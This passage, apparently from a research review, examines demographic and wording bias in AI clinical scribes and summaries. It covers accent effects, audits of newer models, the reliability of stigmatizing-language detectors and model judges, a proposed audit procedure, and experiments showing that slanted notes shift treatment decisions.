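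Those rates come from yes-or-no actions, and free text surely varies more. An audit therefore has to run each model at least twice on the same dialogue, with nothing added, before it can attribute changes in the notes to identity. The second run costs almost nothing and would be the most valuable addition to any audit that lacks one.

### Identity in the voice

Rickman's and Oracle's methods change written words, but a scribe works from audio, so a patient's accent or dialect can affect the note even if nobody mentions race or origin.

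Speech recognition makes more mistakes with some speakers. Besides the small study of Black and White home-care patients in New York, *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (2025) cites two others. In a 2020 study, major commercial systems had nearly twice the error rate for African American speakers as for White speakers, and a 2025 study found more errors for patients born outside Germany. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) argues that the quality of the note depends largely on the quality of the transcript.

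Zhou and colleagues cite an evaluation in which scribes' transcripts averaged 13.9 errors per note, but only 19.5% of those errors, or about 2.7 per note, reached the note itself. If a group of patients had 50% more transcript errors and the same share got through, their notes would contain about four errors each. This estimate is rough because a language model may correct a garbled "the" but pass on a garbled drug name.

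*AI-Generated Clinical Summaries* (Draper, Leake and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether changing speakers' accents, but not their words, affected the accuracy of one AI scribe's summaries. The team took corrected transcripts of five simulated consultations, on subjects such as headache and sleep apnea, and recreated them with seven accents, mostly using synthetic speech. They compared each summary with its transcript. Most errors were omissions, and the number of errors didn't differ significantly by the patient's accent (p = 0.851) or the doctor's (p = 0.98).

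This is good evidence against a very large effect of accent in that product, but weaker evidence against a moderate one, because the accent test covered 70 consultations, or about ten per accent. The synthetic voices were also chosen to be intelligible, and they read from a script without the hesitations, dialect grammar or overlapping speech of a real visit. None of the accents was African American English.

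*Clinical AI Scribes Face Speech Variability Test*, an account of the same study on HealthManagement.org, adds that transcripts of accented speech sometimes got final sounds wrong in ways that affected negation. If all errors count equally, mistaking "can't" for "can" counts no more than missing a pleasantry. Speech impairments caused more serious problems. The software transcribed speakers with a cleft palate almost perfectly but did much worse with phonological impairment, in which a speaker leaves out or substitutes whole classes of sounds. The recordings of impaired speech weren't medical conversations, so the test covered only their transcripts.

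The 2026 Veterans Health Administration study in which 11 AI scribes scored below human note takers also included visits where people had accents. According to Federal Practitioner, three people wrote notes on each visit, and six raters scored the human and AI notes out of 50. In one visit, a patient with an accent talked to a pharmacist, and in another, both the clinician and a new patient had accents. EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes* reports that the human notes also scored higher on these two visits, but the differences were not significant. The widest gap was on a back pain visit with background noise, where the human notes scored 43.8 and the AI notes 20.3.

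Accents may still affect scribes' notes. The study tested note quality and can't replace a counterfactual audit, because it had no version of the same visit without the accent. The accented visits therefore differed from the others in more than accent. Accents might also have made the task harder for the human note takers, which would narrow the gap between their notes and the scribes' without improving the scribes' notes. And with three human notes per visit, only a large difference could reach statistical significance.

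In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, several clinicians who use scribes linked wrong terms in drafts to accents or unclear audio. Some had corrected wrong pronouns or, in one case, a draft that gave the patient a spouse's transplant history. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* staged visits with an interpreter who made scripted mistakes. More than half of the mistakes appeared in the notes of the two scribes tested, and mistakes in interpreting the patient's Spanish reached the notes more often than mistakes in interpreting the clinician's English. A patient who needs an interpreter therefore faces a risk that an English-speaking patient doesn't, even if the language model is unbiased.

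### Newer models

By late 2026, the models in Rickman's audit and any that Oracle tested in 2024 were two years old and had long been superseded. Results from these models show what can happen and how to detect it, but not how a current scribe behaves.

Audits of more recent models mostly examine decisions. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* added race and sex labels to 705 dental X-rays and collected 25,380 recommendations from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three models changed some answers, but the largest shift was less than 6% of the gap between adjacent categories. The pattern depended on the model. Claude's forecasts, for example, were slightly worse for Black patients than for White patients and slightly better for Asian patients.

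*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It reports four significant differences in accuracy (three for Claude and one for Gemini) among 108 comparisons between racial groups on written cases. At the usual 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce about five.

Young and Matthews tested 17 models, including one released in October 2026. Six differences between patients remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons within a single model's results, but not after correction across the whole study. In all six, Black patients received higher pain ratings or more frequent opioid offers than White men. The differences between models were much larger. The White male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings.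 Turning on a model's reasoning also changed its usual answers. A hospital therefore can't rely on an audit of a similar product, or even of the same model with other settings.

Small differences in decisions are mildly reassuring about documents, but a rating or a dose leaves no room for a phrase like "health complications".

To settle the question for a particular scribe, an auditor could start with a few hundred scripted visits and a list of the facts each note should contain. Actors from several groups would record every script, with several voices per group for the same reason that Young and Matthews used several names. The auditor would then run three kinds of input through the scribe: the recordings, perfect transcripts with the patient's identity changed, and the same transcripts rerun with nothing changed. Differences that appeared only with the recordings would point to speech recognition,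 while differences that appeared with the perfect transcripts would point to the language model. The rerun transcripts would show how much the notes vary even when the input stays the same. The auditor would also have to set an equivalence margin for missing facts before the test.

None of this is technically difficult. Getting access to the scribes may be harder. The Veterans Health Administration researchers had results for 11 commercial scribes, but Federal Practitioner quotes them as saying that "contractual limitations" kept them from interpreting those results for specific vendors. A hospital that wants to know whether its scribe treats patients alike would need a contract that lets someone test the product and publish the results.

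## How well do the measures detect biased wording?

Even when drafts are perfectly matched, an auditor needs a way to turn each one into a number or a label. Young and Matthews note that published audits of clinical models mostly find bias but differ in what they measure. A poor measure can hide a real difference or create a false one, so auditors need to test the measure before using it to test a model.

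### Word lists

A word list is the fastest measure to run. Software flags every document that contains a listed term, whatever the context. Sethi, Caskey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, searched intensive care notes for addiction-related terms such as "addict". The search took less than a thousandth of a second per note, while the language models they tested took between 1.6 and 46 seconds.

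A word list can flag harmless sentences because most words also have neutral uses. "Bleeding controlled with pressure" is routine, but "she won't control her sugars" blames the patient. "Patient states pain is 7 out of 10" only records who supplied the number, but "patient states she took every dose, but her levels are low" hints that she is lying. "Declined" can describe worsening kidney function, respectfully record a patient's choice ("declined surgery after discussing the risks"), or raise suspicion ("declined to explain the bruises").

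Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, measured how much the meaning of loaded terms depends on context. They compiled 55 terms that clinicians considered loaded, either against the patient or in the patient's favor, and drew 1,015 passages containing them from maternity notes at a New York health system. Clinicians labeled 54% of the passages neutral, 27% favorable and 19% stigmatizing. "Difficult", for example, could describe a baby's delivery, and "happy" appeared in passages with all three labels. A program that flagged every passage as stigmatizing would have been wrong about four times out of five, though it would do better if its word list left out complimentary terms like "pleasant".

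Lists of terms work much better for language about addiction. Sethi and colleagues found a listed term in 42,641 notes and, after review, classed 90% of those notes as stigmatizing. Terms like "alcohol abuse" count as stigmatizing almost wherever they appear. Most of the exceptions were easy to understand, such as a "junky" cough or a patient's own description of being drunk.

A list of stigmatizing words can't detect an omission, because a summary that leaves out Mrs. Hall's falls may contain none of those words. Rickman could detect missing illnesses by using lists of medical terms to count what a summary ought to contain. But Llama 3 and Gemma searched the source texts for relevant phrases before Rickman edited the lists by hand, so the lists may lack conditions that both models missed.

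Counts of single words are also easy to misread. Gemma used "unable" more often for men than for women, which seems to emphasize men's needs. But it also used "able" more often for men (848 times, against 689 for women), which seems to downplay those needs unless many of those uses were "not able".

### Sentiment scores and directness

Sentiment tools rate how positive or negative a text is. Before using three of them on summaries, Rickman tested them on male and female versions of the source texts. The versions described the same needs and differed only in sex, so their scores should have matched. One tool, based on a small language model called DistilBERT, scored them significantly differently. Rickman dropped it because it could have falsely indicated bias in an unbiased model.

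The two remaining tools passed that test, but their scores had a correlation of only 0.09, so one tool's scores accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the other's. Regard is designed to detect demographic bias, while SiEBERT was trained on reviews and social media posts. As summaries got longer, Regard rated them more positive and SiEBERT rated them more negative. Both tools found that Gemma's summaries were more positive about women, which is more convincing than either result alone, but at least one of the tools must be a poor measure of tone in care records.

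Sentiment scores also mix tone with content. "He has dementia and is incontinent" states bad news neutrally, and a summary can get a more positive score by leaving that information out.

Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, argues that sentiment misses how certain and directive a text is, and proposes separate scores. Although the study concerned climate campaign messages, one of its formulas could apply to care records:

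M = (C − H) / (C + H),

where C is the number of certainty markers, such as "will" and "must", and H is the number of hedges, such as "might" and "could". "He will need daily help" scores 1 and "she might need some help" scores −1, a difference that a sentiment tool could easily miss.

The formula is hard to apply to medical text, though. A hedge like "could be pneumonia" is often good practice, and many sentences contain no markers. Gemma's typical contrast between a man who "is unable" to do something and a woman who "requires assistance" would leave both C and H at zero, so the score would be undefined.

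### Trained classifiers and prompted models

A classifier labels a passage using its context. Developers can fine-tune a model for the task, which means training it further on labeled examples, or they can simply describe the task to a general model in a prompt. *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt* compared the two approaches using a score called F1. If precision is the share of flagged passages that deserve the flag, and recall is the share of deserving passages that get one, then

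F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Landi and colleagues averaged the F1 scores for the stigmatizing, favorable and neutral labels. With a plain prompt, Llama 3.3 scored 0.34. Telling it which word to focus on raised the score to 0.78, and better instructions with examples raised it to 0.84. GatorTron, a model trained on clinical text and about 200 times smaller, scored 0.96 after fine-tuning.

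*Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* argues for prompting on the grounds that trained classifiers generally need thousands to tens of thousands of labeled examples. GatorTron needed only about 600, so the need for labeled data looks like a weaker objection to trained classifiers than it used to be.

The more serious objection is that fine-tuning didn't transfer well. On 275 passages from a Boston hospital's discharge summaries, GatorTron's score fell to 0.66. (Landi and colleagues report a 44% drop, but the drop calculated from their scores is 31%.) The best prompted model scored 0.62, and the margins of error overlapped. A small Llama model that had scored 0.95 in New York after fine-tuning scored 0.56 in Boston, worse than the larger models with good prompts. The advice in the title therefore holds for notes like those used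 in training, but may not hold for others.

Landi and colleagues attribute most of the drop to medical specialty. For example, "argumentative" was neutral in Boston when a wife was describing her husband, but stigmatizing in New York when a clinician applied it to a woman refusing a cesarean. Specialty may explain the drop, but the study can't separate it from two other differences between the sets of notes. They came from different hospitals, and the Boston set included exactly five passages for each word, however rare the word was. People wrote all the notes, so a hospital would have to test such a classifier on AI drafts before using it on them.

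*Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* (Xavier, Carrington and Lambert, 2026) shows how much a prompted model's results depend on its settings. Two members of the research team independently labeled 3,643 notes from one teaching hospital, and a third settled disagreements. They classed 1,783 notes as stigmatizing and 1,860 as not. Two small Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, then labeled the same notes at three temperatures, with and without six examples in the prompt.

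Accuracy ranged from 51.9% to 70.2% across the 12 settings. Labeling every note "not stigmatizing" would have been 51.1% accurate. The examples improved accuracy mostly because they led the models to flag many more notes. At the lowest temperature, the larger model flagged 302 notes without examples and 2,656 with them. Many of the wrongly flagged notes were long and described complicated illness in neutral terms, such as "controlled diabetes".

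Xavier and colleagues also report that accuracy varied by type of note, from 56% for plans of care to 69% for emergency department notes. Plans of care scored lower because about 60% of them were stigmatizing, compared with 33% of the emergency notes, and most of the 12 settings pooled in these figures missed the majority of stigmatizing notes. If the plans of care had had the same share of stigmatizing notes as the emergency notes, the models would have labeled about 70% of them correctly, so the difference in accuracy doesn't mean that plans of care are harder to judge.

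These were small models from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better. An auditor should still report how many stigmatizing notes a detector finds and how many other notes it wrongly flags, because accuracy alone doesn't distinguish missed notes from false alarms.

### How false alarms distort a rate

Nearly half of the notes in that test were stigmatizing, but stigmatizing notes are rare in ordinary records. If a share t of notes is truly stigmatizing, and a detector flags a share s of those and a share f of the rest, the rate it reports is

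reported rate = s × t + f × (1 − t).

The table applies this formula to four of the 12 settings, assuming a true rate of 2.5%, as in Himmelstein and colleagues' admission notes.

| Llama model and prompt | Temperature | Stigmatizing notes flagged (s) | Other notes flagged (f) | Reported rate if the true rate is 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, no examples | 0.25 | 2.0% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 8 billion, no examples | 0.25 | 15.2% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
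| 3 billion, six examples | 0.75 | 38.2% | 9.0% | 9.8% |
| 8 billion, six examples | 0.25 | 94.1% | 52.6% | 53.7% |

The setting with the highest accuracy in the study would flag more than half of all notes as stigmatizing, but only about one in 23 of the flagged notes would be stigmatizing. In the second row, the share of notes flagged is almost right only because the misses and false alarms happen to cancel out. About four-fifths of those flagged notes would be harmless.

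An auditor who knows s and f can solve the formula for t, but this works badly when f is large. In the last row, an error of one percentage point in f would change the estimated true rate from 2.5% to 4.8%, and an error of that size is quite likely when f is measured on 1,860 non-stigmatizing notes.

Much better detectors have the same problem. Sethi and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on addiction-related language, and it scored 0.978 on 4,144 notes from a Wisconsin health system, half of them stigmatizing. On the full set of 288,130 notes, of which only 0.72% were stigmatizing, its score fell to 0.759. Those scores imply that the model caught about 97% of the stigmatizing notes and wrongly flagged about 1.25% of the others. At those rates, nearly two-thirds of the flagged notes were false alarms, and counting the flagged notes would have given a rate of 1.9%, more than twice the true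 one.

False alarms can also hide a difference between groups. Suppose the true rates are 2.5% for White patients and 3.2% for Black patients. The detector in the last row of the table would report 53.7% and 54.0%, shrinking the relative difference from more than a quarter to less than 1%.

Detection errors can also create an apparent difference between groups. Suppose that 2.5% of notes in each of two groups are stigmatizing and that a detector catches 90% of them. If it wrongly flags 1% of the other notes in the first group and 2% in the second, perhaps because more patients in the second group have "controlled diabetes", it will flag 3.2% of all notes in the first group and 4.2% in the second. That gap is wider than the one Himmelstein and colleagues found between Black and White patients.

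A counterfactual audit mostly avoids this problem, because both versions of a case contain the same diabetes. It can still mislead if the detector reacts to the stated identity, as Rickman's rejected sentiment tool did. Researchers can check any detector the same way, by running it on texts that differ only in the stated identity and seeing whether its output changes.

### Model judges

A model judge is a general language model that an auditor prompts to assess another model's text. It can answer more complicated questions than a classifier can, such as whether a note omits a patient's fall or describes one patient more warmly than another.

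Language models used as judges are very good at finding facts. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), GPT-5.1 performed tasks such as listing the diagnoses in a text and deciding whether a model had repeated a clinician's suggestion. When a clinician checked the work, precision was at least 0.95 and recall at least 0.96 on every task. This suggests that a judge could look for inclusion bias in thousands of documents by checking drafts against a list of facts.

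Recent model judges may also be good at recognizing unequal treatment. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) used Anthropic's Opus 4.8 to label whether each of 720 items, on subjects such as hiring, housing and criminal justice, treated a group equally, as privileged or as marginalized. The model's labels matched a human reader's on 98.8% of the items. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.978.

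The only human reader was one of the researchers, who couldn't see the judge's labels but knew the study's hypotheses. None of the items were medical. The judge flagged unequal treatment in six of the 415 items that the reader considered equal, a false-alarm rate of 1.4%. If a judge had the same false-alarm rate on a set of notes of which 1% were stigmatizing, it would produce more false alarms than correct flags.

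Tone is harder to judge than facts. In *The Biased Oracle* (2025), GPT-4o tended to rate its own medical explanations as more empathetic than four human readers did. The gap was widest where the readers disagreed, so GPT-4o was least reliable in the cases where an auditor would most want help. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) warns that such favoritism can distort a comparison between models even when the judge model's overall agreement with people looks high. A hospital choosing between two AI scribes should therefore avoid a judge model from the same family as either scribe's model.

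Favoritism matters less when one model wrote both Mr. Hall's note and Mrs. Hall's, since it should raise both scores equally. The greater danger in that case is that the judge applies its own stereotype, for instance by treating "anxious" as a symptom in him and a personality trait in her. An auditor can replace names and pronouns with neutral ones before the judge scores the notes, then restore them in a sample to see whether the scores change.

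### Expert readers

Every detector described so far learned from human labels or was judged by its agreement with them, so its errors partly depend on how well people agree. Landi and colleagues asked four people with medical training to rate each word in general, with invented sentences as examples. The raters agreed 80% of the time on whether a word was stigmatizing but only 48% of the time on whether it was favorable. Their average ratings classed "groomed" as both stigmatizing and favorable. Agreement was higher when three clinicians labeled the words in passages from real notes (0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.77 and 0.40 for the general ratings). This is a good reason to show readers the actual passages.

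Human labels also miss some stigma. Sethi and colleagues classed 34,463 notes as non-stigmatizing because they contained no listed term. Their fine-tuned model later disagreed with 93 of the study's non-stigmatizing labels. An addiction specialist reviewed these cases and agreed with the model in ten, or about one in nine of its apparent false alarms. The same review gave a reason for caution about models' explanations, because the model reversed 45 of the 93 flags when asked to explain them.

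Clinicians may also not be the best judges of language that hurts patients. *From Context to Care* points out that clinicians, patients, caregivers and communities use language differently, which affects whether a detector is fair. A nurse may read "poor historian" as shorthand for an incomplete history, while the patient reads it as an insult. Clinicians are the right readers for judging whether a note will prejudice the next doctor, but patients should do the labeling when the concern is damage to their trust.

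Experts can judge hints and context that software misses, but they can't spot an omission in a well-written note without the source or the matching note to compare it with. They are also slow, so it is more practical to have them label a sample and use it to measure how often an automated detector is wrong. The sample has to include documents the detector didn't flag in order to show what it misses.

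### Correcting for many comparisons

If 1,000 words are tested for differences between men and women at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 50 significant results. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. It protects against even one false finding but misses many real differences.

Rickman used the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method. It ranks the p-values of m tests from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank i for which

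p ≤ (i / m) × 0.05.

That result and all those ranked above it count as significant. If the tests are independent, on average no more than 5% of the significant results will be false positives.

Rickman compared four themes in four models, a total of 16 tests. Five had p-values below 0.05. The largest of these, 0.035, was for the older model T5, which used 6,470 subjective terms for men and 6,232 for women. Correcting for multiple tests lowered the threshold for the fifth-smallest p-value to 5/16 × 0.05, or about 0.016, so T5's difference was no longer significant. The other four differences remained significant: Gemma's in physical health, mental health and appearance, and BART's in subjective language. For single words, Rickman also required a significant difference in a regression that accounted for which document the word came from.

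Whether a difference is statistically significant can depend on which tests are included in the correction for multiple comparisons. Young and Matthews found six differences that were significant after correction within one model's results but not after correction across the whole study. A company could therefore make a real difference non-significant by adding hundreds of irrelevant comparisons, and a critic could make a difference appear significant by reporting only a few. The auditor should list every test before generating any documents.

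### An audit procedure

An audit should start with the people who will use the documents or are described in them. These clinicians, managers and patients can agree on which document to test, how large a difference would matter, and whether it would be worse to approve a biased tool or reject a fair one. A few simulated data sets will then show how many cases the audit needs. Asking the model to invent a typical patient population would add little at this stage, because a model that invents a skewed population can still document real patients well.

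The auditor then validates each measure on documents like those in the audit, using hand-labeled samples and the identity-swap check. A script should generate the drafts, because typing requests into a chatbot makes it hard to keep settings fixed and save every output.

Published methods give human raters different tasks. *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* has raters look directly for bias, including stereotyped language, inaccuracy about particular groups and withheld opportunities. It provides separate forms for a single answer, two answers to the same question, and answers to two questions that differ only in the person's identity or a similar detail. *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality*, a study of nursing care plans written by a model, instead counts the themes in each text and has experts rate its clinical quality.

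For demographic bias, rating quality seems safer, because raters don't need to know that the audit is about race or sex. The audit can detect bias by comparing the ratings between groups. This would miss wording that demeans everyone equally, for which the toolbox's form for a single answer is better suited. A thorough audit would use both methods and also apply them to human-written notes on the same encounters.

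The last step is to keep checking after the tool is in use, since vendors change their models and prompts. A review of 200 recent notes every three months could catch gross errors. If 2.5% of notes contain stigmatizing language, however, the sample would include about five of them, and an auditor could easily mistake a doubling of the rate for chance variation. Rerunning the original matched cases after each update would be more informative, because the auditor can generate as many drafts as the comparison needs.

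## Does biased wording change decisions about the person?

Experiments with medical trainees and language models suggest that readers don't discount slanted wording, but the notes in those experiments often differed in more than wording, and the evidence from real patients is harder to interpret. A doctor who reads that a patient "claims his pain is 10 out of 10" still learns the rating, which a summary that left out the pain would not provide. Stylistic bias would therefore do less harm than missing facts if readers discounted the wording, although it would still hurt patients who read their own notes.

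### Trainees reading a slanted note

Goddu and colleagues published the best-known experiment in 2018. They invented a patient, Mr. R, a 28-year-old man who comes to an emergency department during an attack of severe pain caused by sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder. They wrote two versions of his chart and randomly assigned one to each of 413 medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training) at one medical center.

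The stigmatizing version drew on real records from the same center. In it, Mr. R "is insisting" that his pain is "still a 10" and "refuses" his oxygen mask. In the neutral version, he "still has 10/10 pain" and does not tolerate the mask. The stigmatizing version also mentions that he was hanging out with friends outside McDonald's, which has no medical relevance but hints at poverty.

Readers of the stigmatizing chart had more negative attitudes toward Mr. R. They averaged 20.3 on a scale from 7 to 35, while readers of the neutral chart averaged 25.1. The residents also answered two questions about pain treatment, which were scored together from 2 (weakest treatment) to 7 (strongest). They averaged 4.7 after the stigmatizing chart and 5.3 after the neutral one. These are the corrected figures; the original abstract gave different ones. The 0.6-point gap is modest, but one point on the first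 question could separate ketorolac, which isn't an opioid, from 4 mg of morphine.

More than half of those who read the stigmatizing chart thought its author had a negative attitude toward Mr. R, and many could identify the phrases that gave them that impression. They were asked about this only after choosing treatments, so a warning beforehand might have helped.

Later experiments have had similar results. In *Effects of Stigmatizing Language on Trainees’ Clinical Decision-Making in Substance Use Disorders*, Sheth, Wilson and colleagues (2025) gave 366 medical students a neutral or stigmatizing description of a patient in opioid withdrawal. Students who read the stigmatizing version chose less effective treatment, but the wording accounted for only 1.3% of the variation in treatment choices, compared with 3.3% for the amount of teaching students had received about addiction.

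Slanted wording may also make listeners forget facts. In *Biased Language in Simulated Handoffs and Clinician Recall and Attitudes* (Wesevich, Langan and colleagues, 2024), 169 trainees heard recorded handoffs, the briefings that doctors give when they transfer a patient's care to a colleague. After handoffs in which the speaker blamed the patient, 77% of answers to a question about key clinical information were correct, compared with 93% after neutral ones. However, part of the gap may be due to a clearer instruction in one of the neutral handoffs. The correct answer for that patient was that she could eat. The biased speaker tells the listener to let her eat "if she's bugging you", while the neutral speaker explains that the listener can lift the fasting order and order her a diet.

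### Nine models reading slanted notes

In *Artificial Intolerance* (2026), Huang, Zhou and colleagues at Johns Hopkins, two of whom had worked on the 2018 experiment, ran a similar one on nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The team wrote neutral notes about patients with four often stigmatized conditions, then replaced up to 21 passages in each note with language that doubted, blamed or demeaned the patient. The models chose one of four responses, which the team scored by how much care each offered.

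| Condition | 0 points | 50 points | 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sickle cell disease | Ketorolac | 4 mg of morphine or 1 mg of hydromorphone, a stronger opioid | 4 mg of hydromorphone |
| Obesity with knee pain | Continue the current plan | MRI scan or referral to a surgeon | Both |
| Cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) | Stress the importance of following treatment | Also admit to hospital to remove fluid, or also refer for transplant evaluation | Both |
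| Fibromyalgia (widespread pain) | Stress the importance of following treatment | Also offer the drug pregabalin, or also complete forms for workplace accommodations | Both |

The effect of the wording is the average score for the slanted notes minus the average for the neutral ones. If a model offered 20 of every 100 patients one measure instead of both, its average would fall by 10 points.

Each condition had 15 versions of the note, and each version had 128 variants with different names, ages and other personal details. The nine models made 69,120 treatment decisions in total. All nine tended to offer less care when the note contained stigmatizing language. A single stigmatizing sentence produced a significant change, and the effect grew as the team added more.

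Language that doubted the patient reduced treatment the most. The effect was largest for fibromyalgia, followed by obesity, cirrhosis and sickle cell disease. Huang and colleagues suggest that fibromyalgia is especially vulnerable because no objective test can confirm the patient's account. This fits the police dispatch study, in which demographic details mattered most in ambiguous calls. Among the models, Qwen and DeepSeek changed their treatment decisions the most and GLM the least.

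The sickle cell note closely resembles the published 2018 chart, which may have been in the models' training data. But treatment changed least for sickle cell disease, so exposure to the chart can't explain the overall result.

Wording affected decisions far more than the patient's stated demographics. Huang and colleagues conclude that the main source of bias is shifting from explicit identity to the language of the notes. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the stigmatizing versions changed up to 21 passages, while changing the patient's race altered only a few words. The team also didn't vary race in the sickle cell notes, where every patient was Black.

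A model's response to wording can also produce a racial disparity. In Beach and colleagues' data, clinicians cast doubt on Black patients more often than on White patients, so a model that ignored race but offered less care when a note used doubting words such as "claims" would still offer Black patients less care on average. A counterfactual audit that changed only the stated race would miss this disparity.

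### Was it only the wording?

Huang and colleagues kept vital signs and laboratory results identical, but some other facts changed. In the neutral sickle cell note, the patient has about eight to ten pain crises a year, for which he typically needs opioids in the emergency department. The stigmatizing version replaces this with "narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently", which omits the pain crises and gives no number. In the obesity notes, the reason for the limited knee examination changes from "discomfort" in the neutral version to "poor effort" in the stigmatizing one, which removes evidence of pain. Some of the drop in treatment may therefore be a response to different facts.

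Doubt can also be informative. A doctor who writes that a patient with cirrhosis "claims to have remained abstinent" may have good reason to be skeptical, and abstinence matters for a transplant, so a reader may be reasonable to take that doubt into account. But doctors express doubt about some groups more than others, and a reader who trusts every doubt equally will pass on their bias.

The treatment score also counts more care as better care, although a scan and a surgical referral may not be right for every patient with a sore knee. The score therefore shows that wording changed the decisions, but not that it made them wrong. The models ran with reasoning turned off or set to its minimum, and more reasoning reduced the effect but did not remove it.

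Huang and colleagues also had the models rate their attitudes toward the patients, and these scores fell in every model and condition. They interpret this as damage to the models' internal picture of the patient, which goes too far because they didn't examine the models' internal activity. One questionnaire item, for instance, is how likely the patient is to abuse drugs, and the stigmatizing sickle cell note includes the statement that he "frequently overuses oxycodone", so a model may have given a worse score partly because it used the information it had.

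### Evidence from real care

In observational studies, stigmatizing notes are often associated with poor outcomes. *Stigmatizing Language, Patient Demographics, and Errors in the Diagnostic Process* (2024) examined more than 2,300 patients at 29 hospitals who died or moved to intensive care within 48 hours of admission. Federal Practitioner reported that 23.2% had at least one diagnostic error. Stigmatizing language appeared in the notes of 8.2% of patients with an error and 4.1% of the rest. These figures imply that about 38% of patients with stigmatizing notes had an error, compared with 22% of the others.

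The association remained after adjustment for factors such as race. But a doctor who has stopped believing a patient may both write "claims" and skip a test, and in that case deleting the word would not change the decision to skip the test.

Scroggins, Hulchafo and colleagues (2025), in *Documentation of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records and Birth Outcomes*, studied 18,897 patients admitted to two US hospitals to give birth. Patients whose records contained stigmatizing language had 68% higher odds of heavy bleeding after birth and, in low-risk pregnancies, 36% higher odds of a cesarean. The outcome may have come before the wording, since staff have more occasion to write "poor effort with pushing" when a long labor ends in a cesarean.

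The pattern also reversed for some patients. White patients whose notes portrayed them as difficult had 63% lower odds of a low-risk cesarean than White patients whose notes didn't. For Black patients, the same model implies odds about 29% higher (0.37 × 3.49 = 1.29). Scroggins and colleagues suggest that social advantage may protect White patients from the effects of stigma. That could explain why the language didn't harm them, but it is less convincing as an explanation for such a large apparent benefit. Unmeasured differences between the patients seem at least as likely to explain it.

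*Deadly Stigma* (Singh, 2026) comes closer to showing cause and effect. Electronic records typically label a patient obese at a body mass index (BMI) of 30, so a patient at 30.1 gets the label and one at 29.9 doesn't, although their health is almost the same. Singh found that deaths in hospital jumped at this cutoff and that patients just above it received less diagnostic effort. In a check that excluded patients within 0.1 of the cutoff, the jump was 0.6 percentage points, from a base of about 1%. Deaths did not jump significantly at a BMI of 25, 35 or 40.

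This is evidence about a label, not about how doctors phrase their notes. Singh found that stigmatizing language increased at the cutoff among the providers who used it most, and that the same providers drove the rise in deaths. But the language came from discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a stay, so it can't have caused a death during that stay. It is more likely a sign of the provider's attitude. Park and colleagues describe similar evidence from a survey of 655 emergency physicians. Those who used the word "sickler" tended to have more negative attitudes toward patients with sickle cell disease, and physicians with such attitudes tended to follow pain treatment guidelines less closely.

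If a doctor's wording mainly reflects the doctor's attitude, these associations may not carry over to AI drafts. An AI scribe may write "claims" even when the doctor believes the patient. Any harm would then have to come from the word's effect on later readers, which the experiments test more directly.

These studies all concern medicine. A prosecutor who reads "fled" instead of "left" may react as the residents did, and may have less other information to weigh against it. But this is an inference, since doctors and lawyers have different training and make different decisions.

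### The loop between notes and models

Language models now read records as well as write them, so they can copy a biased phrase from one document to the next. Suppose a nurse writes that the 70-year-old woman whose water pill makes her dizzy is "noncompliant with diuretic". A model summarizes her chart before her next visit and keeps the word "noncompliant". Her doctor reads the summary, doesn't ask why she skips pills, and signs a new note that repeats the word. The next summary then draws on two notes that call her noncompliant, and neither mentions the dizziness.

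Both trainees and models made different decisions after reading a slanted note. Clinicians write stigmatizing notes, and Zhou and colleagues also found stigmatizing terms in AI drafts, which clinicians' editing did not reduce overall.

The claims that summaries keep slanted phrases and that repetition strengthens their effect are mostly inference. Huang and colleagues asked models to choose a treatment, not to summarize a chart, so their results don't show how often a summary keeps a slanted phrase. They found a larger effect when a note contained more stigmatizing sentences, which suggests that repetition could matter. But those were different sentences in one note, and a reader might discount the same word copied from note to note.

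Summaries could increase exposure to slanted wording even if nobody copied it. In Himmelstein and colleagues' data, 2.5% of notes about White patients and 3.2% of notes about Black patients contain stigmatizing language. At those rates, a doctor who reads only the latest note will rarely see any, but a model that summarizes 20 notes per patient would be given at least one such note for about 40% of White patients and 48% of Black patients. These estimates assume that the notes are independent, but stigmatizing notes probably cluster in the same patients' charts, which would lower both figures.

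Copying could then make the wording accumulate. Suppose each new summary keeps a share r of the slanted phrases in the previous one and adds a new phrases on average. The average number per summary eventually settles at

a / (1 − r).

With 2.5 new slanted phrases per 100 summaries, the total settles at 5 per 100 if half survive each rewriting and at 25 if nine in ten survive. If nine in ten survive, the total for a group with 3.2 new phrases per 100 would settle at 32. The gap between the groups would then grow from 0.7 phrases per 100 summaries to 7, although the ratio would stay the same. The total would keep growing only if each slanted phrase led to at least one more on average, for example because readers added doubts of their own. Because the total depends so heavily on r, its value is the most important missing number.

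Records could also become training data for later models, but this link is the most speculative because ClinicalBERT's associations often contradicted the patterns in the notes it was trained on.

### A study that could settle the question

An experiment could separate the effect of wording from the effect of missing facts by using three versions of a note. The first would be neutral, the second would contain the same facts but use words like "claims", and the third would be neutral but leave out one important fact. Comparing the decisions readers make from each version would show whether slanted wording or a missing fact does more harm. The readers should be practicing clinicians, because the experiments described above tested only trainees and models.

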